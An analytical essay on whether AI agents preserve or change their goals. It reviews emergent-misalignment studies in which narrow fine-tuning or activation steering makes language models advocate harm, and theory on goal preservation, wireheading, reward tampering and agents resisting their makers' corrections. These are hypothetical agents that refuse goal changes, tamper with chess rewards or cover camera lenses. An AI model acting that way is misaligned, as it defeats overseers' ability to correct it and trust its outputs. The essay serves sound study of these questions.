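Flipping the sign of a goal leaves behaviour the same in every situation if the planner also switches from picking the best plan to picking the worst. A man who always orders the fish may like fish and choose well, or he may hate fish and always choose what he likes least. Similarly, the Gandhi-bot might have a peaceful goal and a good planner, or a T-800's goal and a planner that always picks the worst plan for achieving it.

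Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the reversed pair of planner and reward is about as simple as the original, because a very short program can put a minus sign in front of each part. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the first explanation. People can judge one another's wishes because they already assume a lot about how human beings go wrong, and observation alone cannot supply those assumptions. The Gandhi-bot's makers could inspect its program, but a neural network has no part labelled "planner" or "reward", so researchers have to change it and see what happens.

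### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found something in language models that looked rather like a flipped sign. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study from OpenAI, describes the original experiment. Betley's team paired each of 6,000 requests for programming help with code that contained a security flaw, and trained GPT-4o further on these examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it advocated enslaving humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment because training on narrow examples had produced broad bad behaviour.

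Wang and colleagues got the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, but not with good advice on the same subjects. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, while the ordinary model recommended freelance work.

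Vetter and colleagues measured how often this happens in four smaller models whose parameters anyone can download (one Llama, one Qwen and two Gemmas). They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions, thirty times each. A second model graded the answers. Between 17% and 35% were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. After training on harmless answers from the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

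So most answers from the spoiled models were still not misaligned by this test, whereas a robot with −U would pursue −U every time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the damage as uneven across questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such a model may even keep refusing directly harmful requests while its answers to broader questions get worse. The effect also varies in degree. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only once three quarters of the code examples were bad.

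### Turning a character up or down

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break these activations down into 2.1 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked out the thousand features whose activity had increased most after the bad training, then selected the ten with the strongest effect on behaviour. The top feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

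They could then strengthen or weaken such a feature while the model was running, without any retraining. The method, known as steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

The toxic persona made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers when α was positive, and suppressed such answers in the spoiled models when α was negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes using a negative α to suppress unwanted traits that further training has introduced.

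This α is the closest thing anyone has found in a language model to the commenter's sign. When Vetter and colleagues steered the larger Gemma model with a single feature, which responds to attempts to talk a model into an "evil" mode, 62% of its answers became misaligned, compared with at most 35% after retraining. When they steered the spoiled versions of the smaller Gemma in the opposite direction, also with one feature, only about 1% of answers were misaligned.

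But a model contains many such features, and they don't behave like a sign that can be flipped. Only a fifth of the candidates that Vetter and colleagues tried could produce misalignment. The three strongest in the smaller Gemma produced different characters: one wanted the whole world to worship it, one laid down rules about how men and women should behave, and one tried to rouse the masses. The features that were best at causing misalignment were often poor at correcting it, whereas reversing a real sign would undo the damage.

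Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found something similar about good behaviour. They had three models play up to 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and compared these with the activations when the models were acting as the usual helpful assistant. The main difference was a single direction, running from the ordinary assistant to characters quite unlike it. In Llama, the largest of the three models, the characters at the far end included a ghost, a hermit and a bard, though one might have expected a villain. When the researchers pushed the models hard in that direction, the models often began to talk in a mystical, theatrical style.

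Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for this. To predict the text it first learns from, a language model has to imitate all sorts of people, including nasty ones. If it then has to learn to give bad advice, an easy way is to act more like a character who would give it. It then takes on the character's other traits too, including opinions on slavery and bank robbery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. A direction for "evil", extracted from a model before any training as an assistant, also made the finished assistant express more evil. Directions from very early in training had no clear effect.

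Vetter and colleagues trained models on web pages, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the harmful features. This did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on the same material did once a language model had turned it into questions and answers. Apparently a model can be trained on text about villains without becoming misaligned, as long as it isn't trained to answer like a villain.

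### How little it takes to undo

Retraining can repair a misaligned language model quickly, but not as completely as flipping a sign back would. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, left 0.5%. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the advice had apparently suppressed the nasty character without removing the habit that first brought it out.

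In all these cases, people changed the models by introducing the bug, choosing the examples or setting α. The experiments therefore do not show whether an agent would choose such a change for itself.

The models that drifted out of character during ordinary conversations come closest to an exception. Lu and colleagues simulated a user in emotional distress talking to Llama. The model moved steadily away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. The user's messages caused this drift, without any retraining or direct change to the model's activations. Conversations about programming had no such effect. The researchers could largely prevent the harm by keeping the activations within their normal range along that one direction.

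## Why would an agent keep the goals it has?

A Gandhi-bot that could rewrite its own program would have to decide whether to correct the sign. Most writers expect it to refuse, because it would have to judge the new goal by the one it already has.

### The murder pill

In Yudkowsky's example, the real Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he foresees that he would then kill people and he doesn't want them to die.

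Gandhi decides whether to take the pill before it has changed him, so he decides by his present, peaceful wishes. He also has to predict how it would change his behaviour, since he would not object if he thought it was an aspirin. He then compares the futures with and without the pill and judges the one with the murders to be worse. He would be glad afterwards that he had taken it, but that gives him no reason to take it now, because he does not want to become a murderer, even a happy one.

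Omohundro applied the same argument to machines in general in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), whatever their goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent are still working towards it. He called goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. A machine could protect its goals without any feelings about them.

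Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity and considered it in one sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of one particular machine may not matter to it. A Gandhi-bot that had copied itself into a new body would lose little if engineers scrapped the old one, but far more if they replaced its goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it.

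Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains how a very intelligent machine could consider whether its goal was a good one and still keep it. The machine in the example exists to make as many paperclips as possible, and something has prompted it to consider whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't switched yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. In most situations, keeping the paperclip goal would lead to more paperclips, so the machine would keep it.

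The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems were worth more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is hard to refute, perhaps suspiciously so, because one could give it after any change of goal. His description of the machine's reflections is more useful because it identifies the standard the machine would use and explains why thinking harder wouldn't supply another.

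### The village in numbers

Suppose the Gandhi-bot scores every outcome like this:

U = −(number of people killed)

The robot's makers point at a village of 200 people and ask the robot to correct the sign in its program. If it keeps its goal, nobody dies and the outcome scores 0. If it becomes a T-800, it destroys the village and the outcome scores −200. The robot keeps its goal because that outcome scores higher.

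Now suppose an upgrade makes the robot ten times as capable. As a T-800 it could kill 2,000 people, so changing its goal scores −2,000, while keeping its goal still scores 0. Its reason to refuse the change is ten times as strong as it was before the upgrade.

This partly supports the commenter's claim that a more capable agent is better at guarding its goals, but the calculation shows only that its motive to guard them grows, not its ability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the makers will break in tonight and correct the sign themselves. The expected loss is 2 lives for the original robot and 20 for the upgraded one, so the upgraded robot, though a pacifist, would accept a precaution that killed ten people, and the original would not. The upgraded robot would probably also be better able to guard its goals, because a better predictor notices more threats, but the makers might acquire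 better tools too.

The calculation also bears on the claim about thresholds, because refusing scores higher whether the T-800 would kill one person or 2,000. Only a robot too weak to hurt anyone has no reason to refuse, since it scores 0 either way. Even that robot would refuse if it expected an upgrade later, because it would have to count the people it would kill after the upgrade.

The designers' disappointment appears nowhere in these sums. The robot may know all about it, and could even measure the makers' satisfaction on a scale of its own: 0 if it stays peaceful, 1,000 if it destroys the village. But U gives their satisfaction no weight, so the score for becoming a T-800 stays the same:

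−200 + 0 × 1,000 = −200

If the robot understood its makers better, it might replace the 1,000 with a more accurate figure, but it would still multiply that figure by zero. The makers' feelings could matter indirectly, for instance if the makers were angry enough to attack the village themselves. Loosemore expected a machine that discovered an incoherence in its design to "spontaneously self-modify". But this kind of agent treats self-modification like any other action, and modifies itself only if doing so scores better than the alternatives.

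The result would be different if the makers had given their own satisfaction some weight. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that what helps with one need not help with the whole set. The paper is about self-preservation, but the point also applies to preserving a goal. Suppose the robot subtracts one point for each person killed and adds half a point for each unit of its makers' satisfaction. Becoming a T-800 now scores −200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 300, and the robot agrees to it. After the tenfold upgrade the score is −2,000 + 500 = −1,500, and it refuses, unless killing more people would also satisfy its makers more. So an agent's wish to avoid killing gives it a reason to stay peaceful, but its other goals may outweigh that reason.

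### Three ways of looking ahead

In these calculations the robot scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how a changed robot would behave. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what happens when an agent fails to do one or both of these things. They wanted to state Omohundro's argument mathematically and find when it fails.

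At each step, the agent in this model acts on the world, observes the result, and chooses any available utility function to have at the next step. No real machine is likely to have such easy access to its own goals, but the exaggeration is deliberate. If an agent keeps its goals even when it can change them at will, an agent with fewer opportunities to change them should keep them too.

The agent adds up the utility of all future steps. It multiplies each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that distant events count for less:

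value = u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ² × u(step 3) + …

Once the agent can change its own goals, this formula is ambiguous. The u could be its current utility function or the one it will have after the change. The agent must also predict its actions at later steps, and it could assume that it will choose them as it does now or as it would after the change.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. If someone offers a hedonistic Gandhi-bot the T-800's goal, the robot scores the massacre as a T-800 would. If we compare the two scales directly, the massacre scores 200 and staying peaceful scores 0, so the robot accepts. The upgrade raises the massacre's score to 2,000, so greater capability makes the change more attractive to this robot.

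A hedonistic agent could do better still by switching to a utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues keep all utilities between 0 and 1, and they prove that no plan is better for such an agent. With γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest value the formula allows.

One example is a generally intelligent AI that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1, a perfect score. A hedonistic agent types the command and loses all interest in chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy that score, and people may find it hard to stop it. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off.

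An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but overlooks how a change of goal would affect its own behaviour. The ignorant Gandhi-bot predicts that it would leave the village in peace even with a T-800's goal. Keeping its goal and adopting the T-800's both score 0, so it has no preference between them. It might install the new goal by accident, or because the goal came with a slightly better battery. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers typically get an agent like this when they treat the machine as separate from the world it acts on and so assume that its actions can never affect the machine itself.

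A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would behave. It foresees the massacre, scores it at −200 and refuses. A realistic chess player would likewise not use the command, because a future self that got full marks for any move would be worse at winning games.

| Gandhi-bot | Scores the future by | Expects to behave like | Stay peaceful | Become a T-800 | Choice |
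|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | a T-800 | 0 | 200 | accepts |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present self | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present goal | a T-800 | 0 | −200 | refuses |

Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill because he cares about what happens in the world and foresees that taking it would lead him to kill people. A Gandhi who cared only about his own pleasure would have taken it to enjoy the murders, and one who didn't understand its effects might have taken it because he expected to go on behaving as before.

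### What the theorem assumes

According to the paper's main theorem, if the realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by the realistic calculation, every later version it turns itself into will also choose the best actions by the original utility function.

The proof considers one replacement at a time. Suppose the agent could replace itself with a version that behaves perfectly except that it destroys any village it meets. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting a village of 200 people. The replacement has an expected score of 0.01 × (−200) = −2, and staying as it is scores 0, so the agent doesn't make the change. The agent in the model never gives any observation a probability of exactly zero, so the same reasoning rules out any version that would do worse in a situation that could arise. The next version must therefore be as good as the present one by the original standard.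 That version faces the same choice about its own successor, and so on.

The theorem does allow harmless changes, such as rewriting the agent's code to run faster. The agent may also adopt a bad rule for situations it will never bring about, so a Gandhi-bot that would never enlist might adopt a terrible rule for how to behave in the army. In 2012 Bill Hibbard, who had objected to the smiley-face story, proved the weaker result that at least one of the agent's best plans leaves it unmodified. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, which could leave themselves unmodified but have no reason to. The newer theorem covers all of a realistic agent's best plans.

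The assumptions are generous. The agent always finds the best action, which agents with limited reasoning power can't do. It also knows exactly how each modification would affect it, and Everitt and colleagues thought the next step should be a theory in which it has to learn this. Its utility function depends only on what happens in the world, not on the modifications themselves. Finally, nobody else can rewrite the agent, which the Gandhi-bot's makers would presumably try to do.

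The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve the information its utility function depends on. A realistic chess player wouldn't change its goal, but it might tamper with the chessboard program so that it received rewards without winning. A Gandhi-bot whose score depended on the number of bodies in a camera image could likewise keep its utility function but become useless as a pacifist, because it could get a perfect score by covering the lens.

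A realistic agent would preserve a wrong goal just as it would a right one. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback because the agent would resist designers who wanted to correct their mistake.

The paper describes a related difficulty for machines that are supposed to learn their goals. Junior, the AI whose idea of happiness improved as it grew, could learn safely because its terminal goal stayed the same. Suppose its makers had instead planned to give it a new utility function whenever it learned something about happiness. A realistic Junior still keen on dopamine drips would want to turn off the learning before the next function arrived, because it would foresee that a better-informed Junior would provide fewer drips.

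Still, a designer may be able to avoid this resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies corrigible goals, meaning goals open to correction. Such goals accept updates, including those people send through a designated channel, and give an agent no incentive to preserve its current goal. The paper also considers the opposite danger, that a goal might encourage an agent to have it changed. To test for this, it caps the value of a future with a changed goal at the value the agent would get with the old goal. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal had been rewarding the change. Someone would have to build a corrigible goal into the machine on purpose, though, because a Gandhi-bot whose goal concerns only the number of deaths would have no reason to adopt one.

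### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler object to the whole argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). They argue that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. It is supposed to hold for any goal, however foolish, so it can't appeal to the goal's merits.

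On a common view, means-rationality requires only that an agent's means and ends fit together. A woman who plans to visit her sister, and knows she must catch a train to do so, is irrational if she keeps the plan but doesn't intend to catch the train. She can fix this either by deciding to catch the train or by giving up the visit. If she gives up the visit, she makes no mistake about means by staying at home.

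Southan defended the argument in a LessWrong thread, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, with the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She had no cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she had dropped the goal, so she didn't fail at a goal she had on either day. Likewise, a Gandhi-bot might delete its peaceful goal on Monday and destroy the village on Tuesday, when keeping people alive would no longer be its goal.

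Southan and colleagues claim only that means-rationality does not prohibit an agent from giving up a goal. They do not predict that machines will abandon their goals. In the thread, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational.

One reader replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. She doesn't press it, and never finishes the wall. According to the reader, she is irrational at the moment she decides against the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is turning down something she needs to get one.

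Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They answer that any failure caused by abandoning a goal comes only after the agent has stopped having that goal. Marian's inventor objected that neglecting the necessary means is what makes someone irrational about means, not the failure that follows.

The reader is right here. A man who wants to live and jumps out of a plane without a parachute is irrational when he jumps, even if he happens to land in a haystack. Since people can be irrational about means without ever failing, we can't use the date of Marian's failure to decide whether she was irrational on the first day.

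Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a novelist might have a sensible excuse each day for not writing and still have no novel at the end of the year. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days without being irrational at any point during them, though neither Andreou nor Tenenbaum was replying to Southan and colleagues.

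### Agents that plan ahead

Several readers in the thread thought that the objection applied only to very short-sighted agents. One described an agent that could choose between two actions. Both would make ten paperclips, but one would also change the agent's goal from making paperclips to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next batch of paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all the paperclips it will make in its lifetime avoids the action that would change its goal.

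If the change takes place on Monday and the massacre on Tuesday, the Gandhi-bot still refuses the change, provided it counts Tuesday's deaths. It then scores the change −200, whereas if it counted only Monday's deaths, it would score both options 0. Discounting the future doesn't alter the decision, though it reduces how much trouble the robot would accept to protect its goal. If γ is 0.9 per day and the massacre is thirty days away, the change scores about −8.5 instead of −200, which is still worse than 0.

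This kind of short-sightedness comes from an agent's goals, not from a lack of intelligence. A robot whose utility function covers only events up to Monday night could foresee a massacre on Tuesday in every detail and still give it no weight, and making it better at prediction would not change that.

Southan denied that the argument was about myopia. An agent, Southan suggested, could judge the future by its present goal and still regard failures as irrelevant if they happened after it had lost that goal. For the Gandhi-bot, this amounts to a different score:

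U = −(number of people killed while the robot has this goal)

If the robot becomes a T-800 on Monday, it loses the goal before it kills anyone, so the massacre scores 0. Staying peaceful also scores 0, so the robot is indifferent between them. Unlike the ignorant agent, it knows what it would do to the village. It also differs from the hedonistic agent because it gives itself no points for the T-800's success. The objection therefore describes a possible agent that plans ahead and has no reason to preserve its goal.

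But the argument is about the original Gandhi-bot, which counts everyone who dies, whatever it wants at the time. For that robot, the change still scores −200. Philosophers may disagree about whether choosing −200 over 0 is irrational, but the prediction requires only that the robot pick the option with the highest score.

People have both kinds of wishes. Ronya may want cake only as long as she has a taste for it, in which case she would be no worse off if she lost it. That may be why her decision seems so harmless, and Southan admitted that cake was not the best case for the argument. Gandhi, however, wants people to stay alive even if he stops caring whether they do, so it would not reassure him to be told that the pill would remove his objections before he killed anybody.

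The timing problem is more damaging to the idea that almost every intelligent agent will preserve its goals. Bostrom's thesis was meant to cover minds quite unlike ours, and some of those might have goals that matter to them only while they have them. One reader in the thread still expected AIs to have self-preserving goals, because humans roughly do, current AIs seem to a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs without them. The reader had also tried to write down goals that don't preserve themselves, and found the results strange. For example, the hedonistic agent, which scores each moment by the goals it has at that moment, would immediately give itself easier ones. Southan found the reader's case plausible, but noted that it relies on assumptions about the AIs people are likely to build. Omohundro and Bostrom had hoped to do without such assumptions.

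Southan advised critics to focus on what it means to have a goal, an issue another reader, Seth Herd, had raised. Herd thought the paper had separated goals from desires, leaving little of what makes something a goal. He said that if he told his boss he had the goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it, that would be more of a lie than a goal.

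## Is it true by definition that an agent follows only its own goals?

The commenter argues that the Gandhi-bot follows its own goals "tautologically" at every level of power, but this argument depends on switching between two meanings of "goal". If it worked, the meaning of the words alone would guarantee that the robot stays peaceful, and Gandhi's pill and the theorem about realistic agents would be unnecessary.

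### Two meanings of "goal"

A man who walks to the harbour every Sunday with a rod and a bucket evidently wants to catch fish. Here "goal" means whatever best explains what he does, and we can call this a descriptive goal. Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the paper on reversed planners, used the word in roughly this way in 2012. His *General purpose intelligence* counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

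A lasting goal is a part of the agent that stays the same and keeps steering its behaviour. A utility function would be a lasting goal if it were part of a program that nothing, including the program itself, ever changed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a similar division in current AI research between behavioural researchers, who infer a system's goals from its actions, and mechanistic researchers, who look for them in its internal states. On one behavioural definition, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that this assumption predicts its moves. Mechanistic researchers might instead train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's activations. The mechanistic approach comes closer to the idea of a lasting goal, but the internal states it identifies may still change over time.

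Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with both approaches. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, we don't know whether it wants that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a particular model fits a particular system.

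The Gandhi-bot raises the same difficulties. On an uninhabited island, it and a T-800 would behave much alike, because there would be nobody to kill or spare. If the Gandhi-bot spared every village until Thursday, its behaviour would fit both the goal "nobody dies" and the goal "nobody dies before Friday". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it.

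### From one meaning to the other

Armstrong points out that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can count as maximising some utility function. This is easy to prove. Suppose the makers show the Gandhi-bot a different village each day from Monday to Friday, and each day it either spares the village or destroys it. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible weeks. Whatever the robot does, we can write down this function afterwards:

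U(week) = 1 if it is the week that actually happened, and 0 otherwise

The robot has then maximised U, even if it spared four villages and destroyed the fifth. In this sense, the robot followed its own goals by definition. But this is true of all 32 possible weeks, so the people in Friday's village can't use it to predict whether the robot will spare them.

Suppose the robot has a lasting goal that nobody should die, and that it can achieve this by leaving the villages alone. Only one of the 32 possible weeks fits, the one in which it spares all five villages. This is a real prediction, which a single destroyed village would prove wrong.

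Not every descriptive goal is as empty as U. A reader of Armstrong's paper remarked that we can model humans as maximising something, but that this does little to compress our preferences. U doesn't compress anything either, since it just repeats the week's record. "It spares villages" is a useful summary of the first four days because it is much shorter than the record. We might reasonably use it to predict Friday, but that would be an ordinary guess from past behaviour and could be wrong.

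The commenter's argument seems to run like this:

1. At any moment, an agent follows the goals it has at that moment.
2. The Gandhi-bot has a peaceful goal.
3. Therefore the Gandhi-bot will follow a peaceful goal at every level of capability.

The first line is true by definition if "goal" means a descriptive goal. But the conclusion requires the robot to have the same goal later, which neither premise guarantees. Similarly, the oldest person in a village is by definition older than everyone else there, but in ten years somebody else will probably be the oldest.

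We could repair the argument by changing the second line to "The Gandhi-bot has a peaceful goal that it will never lose". The conclusion would then follow, but the new premise is a claim about a machine, so somebody would have to show that it is true.

In the thread, the commenter compared the AI to a runner training for a marathon. The runner changes himself in many ways to get fitter, but he wouldn't give up the goal of running the marathon if he was serious about it. Many people do give up halfway through their training. We can say that they weren't serious, but if being serious means never giving up, we can't tell who is serious until race day.

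One could also make the claim true by defining a robot with a new goal as a new agent. The Gandhi-bot would then never become a T-800. Instead, a T-800 would take over its body, and the villagers would be in the same danger.

### Can an agent want to change its highest goal?

The commenter had a better argument, about levels of goals. If the Gandhi-bot stops guarding a bridge, its reason comes from another goal, such as keeping people alive. To revise that goal deliberately, it would need a reason from a still higher goal. Its highest goal has no goal above it, so the bot would have no reason to change it. According to the commenter, an AI that seems to be refining its highest goal must really be obeying a higher one, which includes an instruction to refine the lower one.

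Some possible machines fit this description. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, imagines a hierarchy of utility functions in which the higher ones adjust the lower ones. Such a machine might make paperclips because this serves humanity, then make something else once there were enough. Its lower goals would change, but the utility function at the top would stay the same.

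Dennis, a computer scientist, was replying to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who rejects the common view that an AI cannot rationally change its final goal. In *Fully autonomous AI*, he calls an agent fully autonomous only if it can decide its goal for itself. Dennis expected him to object that the machine in her example was still not fully autonomous, because it could not alter the root. She thought many lay people would call it fully autonomous anyway.

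However, an agent's highest goal may itself give the agent a reason to change that goal. Suppose the makers hold 400 hostages and will kill them all unless the Gandhi-bot installs the T-800's goal. They can inspect its program, so it can't pretend. As a T-800, it would destroy the village of 200 people and then run out of fuel. By its original goal, refusing scores −400 and accepting scores −200, so the robot voluntarily accepts the new goal.

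Such situations may be rare, and the robot would try hard to find an alternative. But one possible case is enough to show that the claim is not true by definition. To predict that the robot will keep its goal, we have to compare the consequences of keeping it and changing it, as in the last section.

The argument also assumes that the levels end in a single goal at the top. Suppose a woman values both her career and her family. Her career gives her a reason to revise what she expects of family life, and later her family gives her a reason to revise her ambitions. After thirty years, both goals may have changed considerably, though she had a reason for every change and never appealed to a higher goal.

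Loosemore's chief defender in the thread doubted that every process that shapes an agent's goals is itself a goal. He said that his visual cortex works as it does without his having a goal that it should. If we count whatever makes an AI intelligent as part of its goals, we might as well call the whole program its utility function. This is a good objection, because a program can contain a routine that alters its goals without having any goal of altering them, just as people's tastes change with age although hardly anyone sets out to change them.

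### The man who lost his faith

Muehlhauser, the former Christian, was the thread's test case. The commenter's side replied that only one of his lower-level goals had changed. This is possible, since a man might join a church because he wants to live by the truth, then leave it for the same reason once he decides its teachings are false.

But another believer might want to serve God for its own sake and value truthfulness only because God commands it. If he lost his faith, he would seem to lose his highest goal. One could still argue that only his belief had changed, and that he would still serve God if he thought there was one. Some former believers might say this of themselves, but not all would.

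To choose between these accounts, we would need to know how Muehlhauser's goals were arranged before he lost his faith, and the reply in the thread contains no evidence about this. If we infer that his faith was a lower goal merely because he gave it up, we could say the same about anyone who gave up anything, and no possible case would count against the theory.

The defender also mentioned people who take drugs to alter drives as basic as their fear of risk. The answer was that a person's reason for wanting the change is his real terminal goal. That is plausible if a timid man takes a pill because he wants to become a surgeon. It doesn't explain the case of a man who gradually stops caring about his football team, since he never decided to stop and had no reason to.

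Perhaps human beings have no highest goal. Another reader of Armstrong's paper thought that we have only tendencies to behave in certain ways, along with some vague values that we express in ordinary language. That reader considered these "pseudo-goals" too weak to make us want to protect them from change, and found it unclear what keeping them would mean. Someone else objected that people do have real goals, such as wanting people to go on living and enjoying their lives, though they pursue them inconsistently.

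If the first reader is right, the argument from levels doesn't apply to us, because we have no top level. It may not apply to every AI either. Dennis points out that the branches of AI concerned with planning and symbolic reasoning usually treat a goal as a state of the world that a machine either brings about or doesn't. Such a machine might aim to make enough paperclips and then choose another goal, without having any final goal. She adds that these branches have no widely accepted way for a machine to invent new goals, so such machines don't meet Totschnig's standard either.

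### Changes that nobody wants

Even when an agent has a highest goal, the argument covers only changes that the agent wants. The commenter knew this and at one point stated the claim more carefully. The commenter described a supreme predator in an unchanging environment, with every means of defending its highest goals, and asked whether it would ever change them in a way that those goals did not provide for. The commenter's answer was a "tautological 'no'".

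With so many conditions, the claim is close to a tautology. If the predator can prevent every change it doesn't want, no unwanted change occurs. But we don't know whether any machine meets the conditions, and the Gandhi-bot certainly doesn't while it is still weak.

An agent may also change its goals by mistake. Dennis notes that no machine can have a perfect model of the world, since the model would have to be as complex as the world itself. So a machine might refuse every action it believed would change its utility function and still choose one that did.

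The commenter gave a similar example in the same thread. Most programs that tinker with their own code will cripple themselves, much as most bacteria die in an environment full of mutagens, but with enough attempts a few may succeed, as resistant strains do. The commenter expected little of the original code to survive in an AI that became superintelligent this way, and thought its goals might well have changed too. So a Gandhi-bot might turn into a T-800 as it grew more capable, even though every version along the way followed its own goals.

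### Possible minds and growing minds

The orthogonality thesis does not fill this gap. Armstrong defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, with much the same exceptions as Bostrom. He says he will not try to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", meaning as an agent changes over time.

Armstrong's argument begins with theoretical agents that have unlimited computing power and can be given any utility function. He then imagines one of them designing a real-world machine that would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have a certain goal must believe that even this designer would fail. A reader pointed out that AIXI, the best known of these agents, can only maximise a signal that reaches its sensors. Armstrong accepted the correction, which weakens the first step but leaves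 the thought experiment about the designer largely intact.

He lists ways to give machines of human ability unusual goals. Engineers could copy the goals of any human being, however odd, or flip a few bits in an existing program and repair any loss of intelligence afterwards. They could also build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart somebody else, which is close to what a flipped sign produces. These methods support the view that a capable Gandhi-bot could exist, but they don't show what would happen to a particular Gandhi-bot after a thousand upgrades.

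Armstrong also discusses the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. He asks why accidents and faulty programming shouldn't make their goals more varied. That would fit the orthogonality thesis, since capable machines would then have all sorts of goals, but it would also give us less reason to expect the Gandhi-bot to stay peaceful.

The table gives four imaginary worlds in which the two claims come apart or hold together:

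| What happens as machines become more capable | Can a capable machine have almost any goal? | Does the Gandhi-bot stay peaceful? |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine keeps its goal | yes | yes |
| Accidents scatter their goals at random | yes | not reliably |
| Every machine becomes peaceful | no | yes |
| Every machine becomes a killer | no | no |

A claim about what can exist is also much easier to satisfy. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article, considers minds whose descriptions are a million bits long. There are 2^1,000,000 of these, and the claim that some mind has a certain goal is true if even one of them has it. The Gandhi-bot, however, has to keep its goal through every upgrade. If each upgrade has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the goal, the chance that it survives a thousand upgrades is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

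The article also says that the thesis should be true in practice and "not true-by-definition". It lists Gandhi's refusal of the pill as a separate argument, needed because a machine might otherwise reject its goal on reflection. It cautions that some agents' apparent utility functions may shift as the agents become more intelligent. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant chance that only some goals could remain stable in powerful machines that reflect on themselves, though he did not consider this the most likely possibility.

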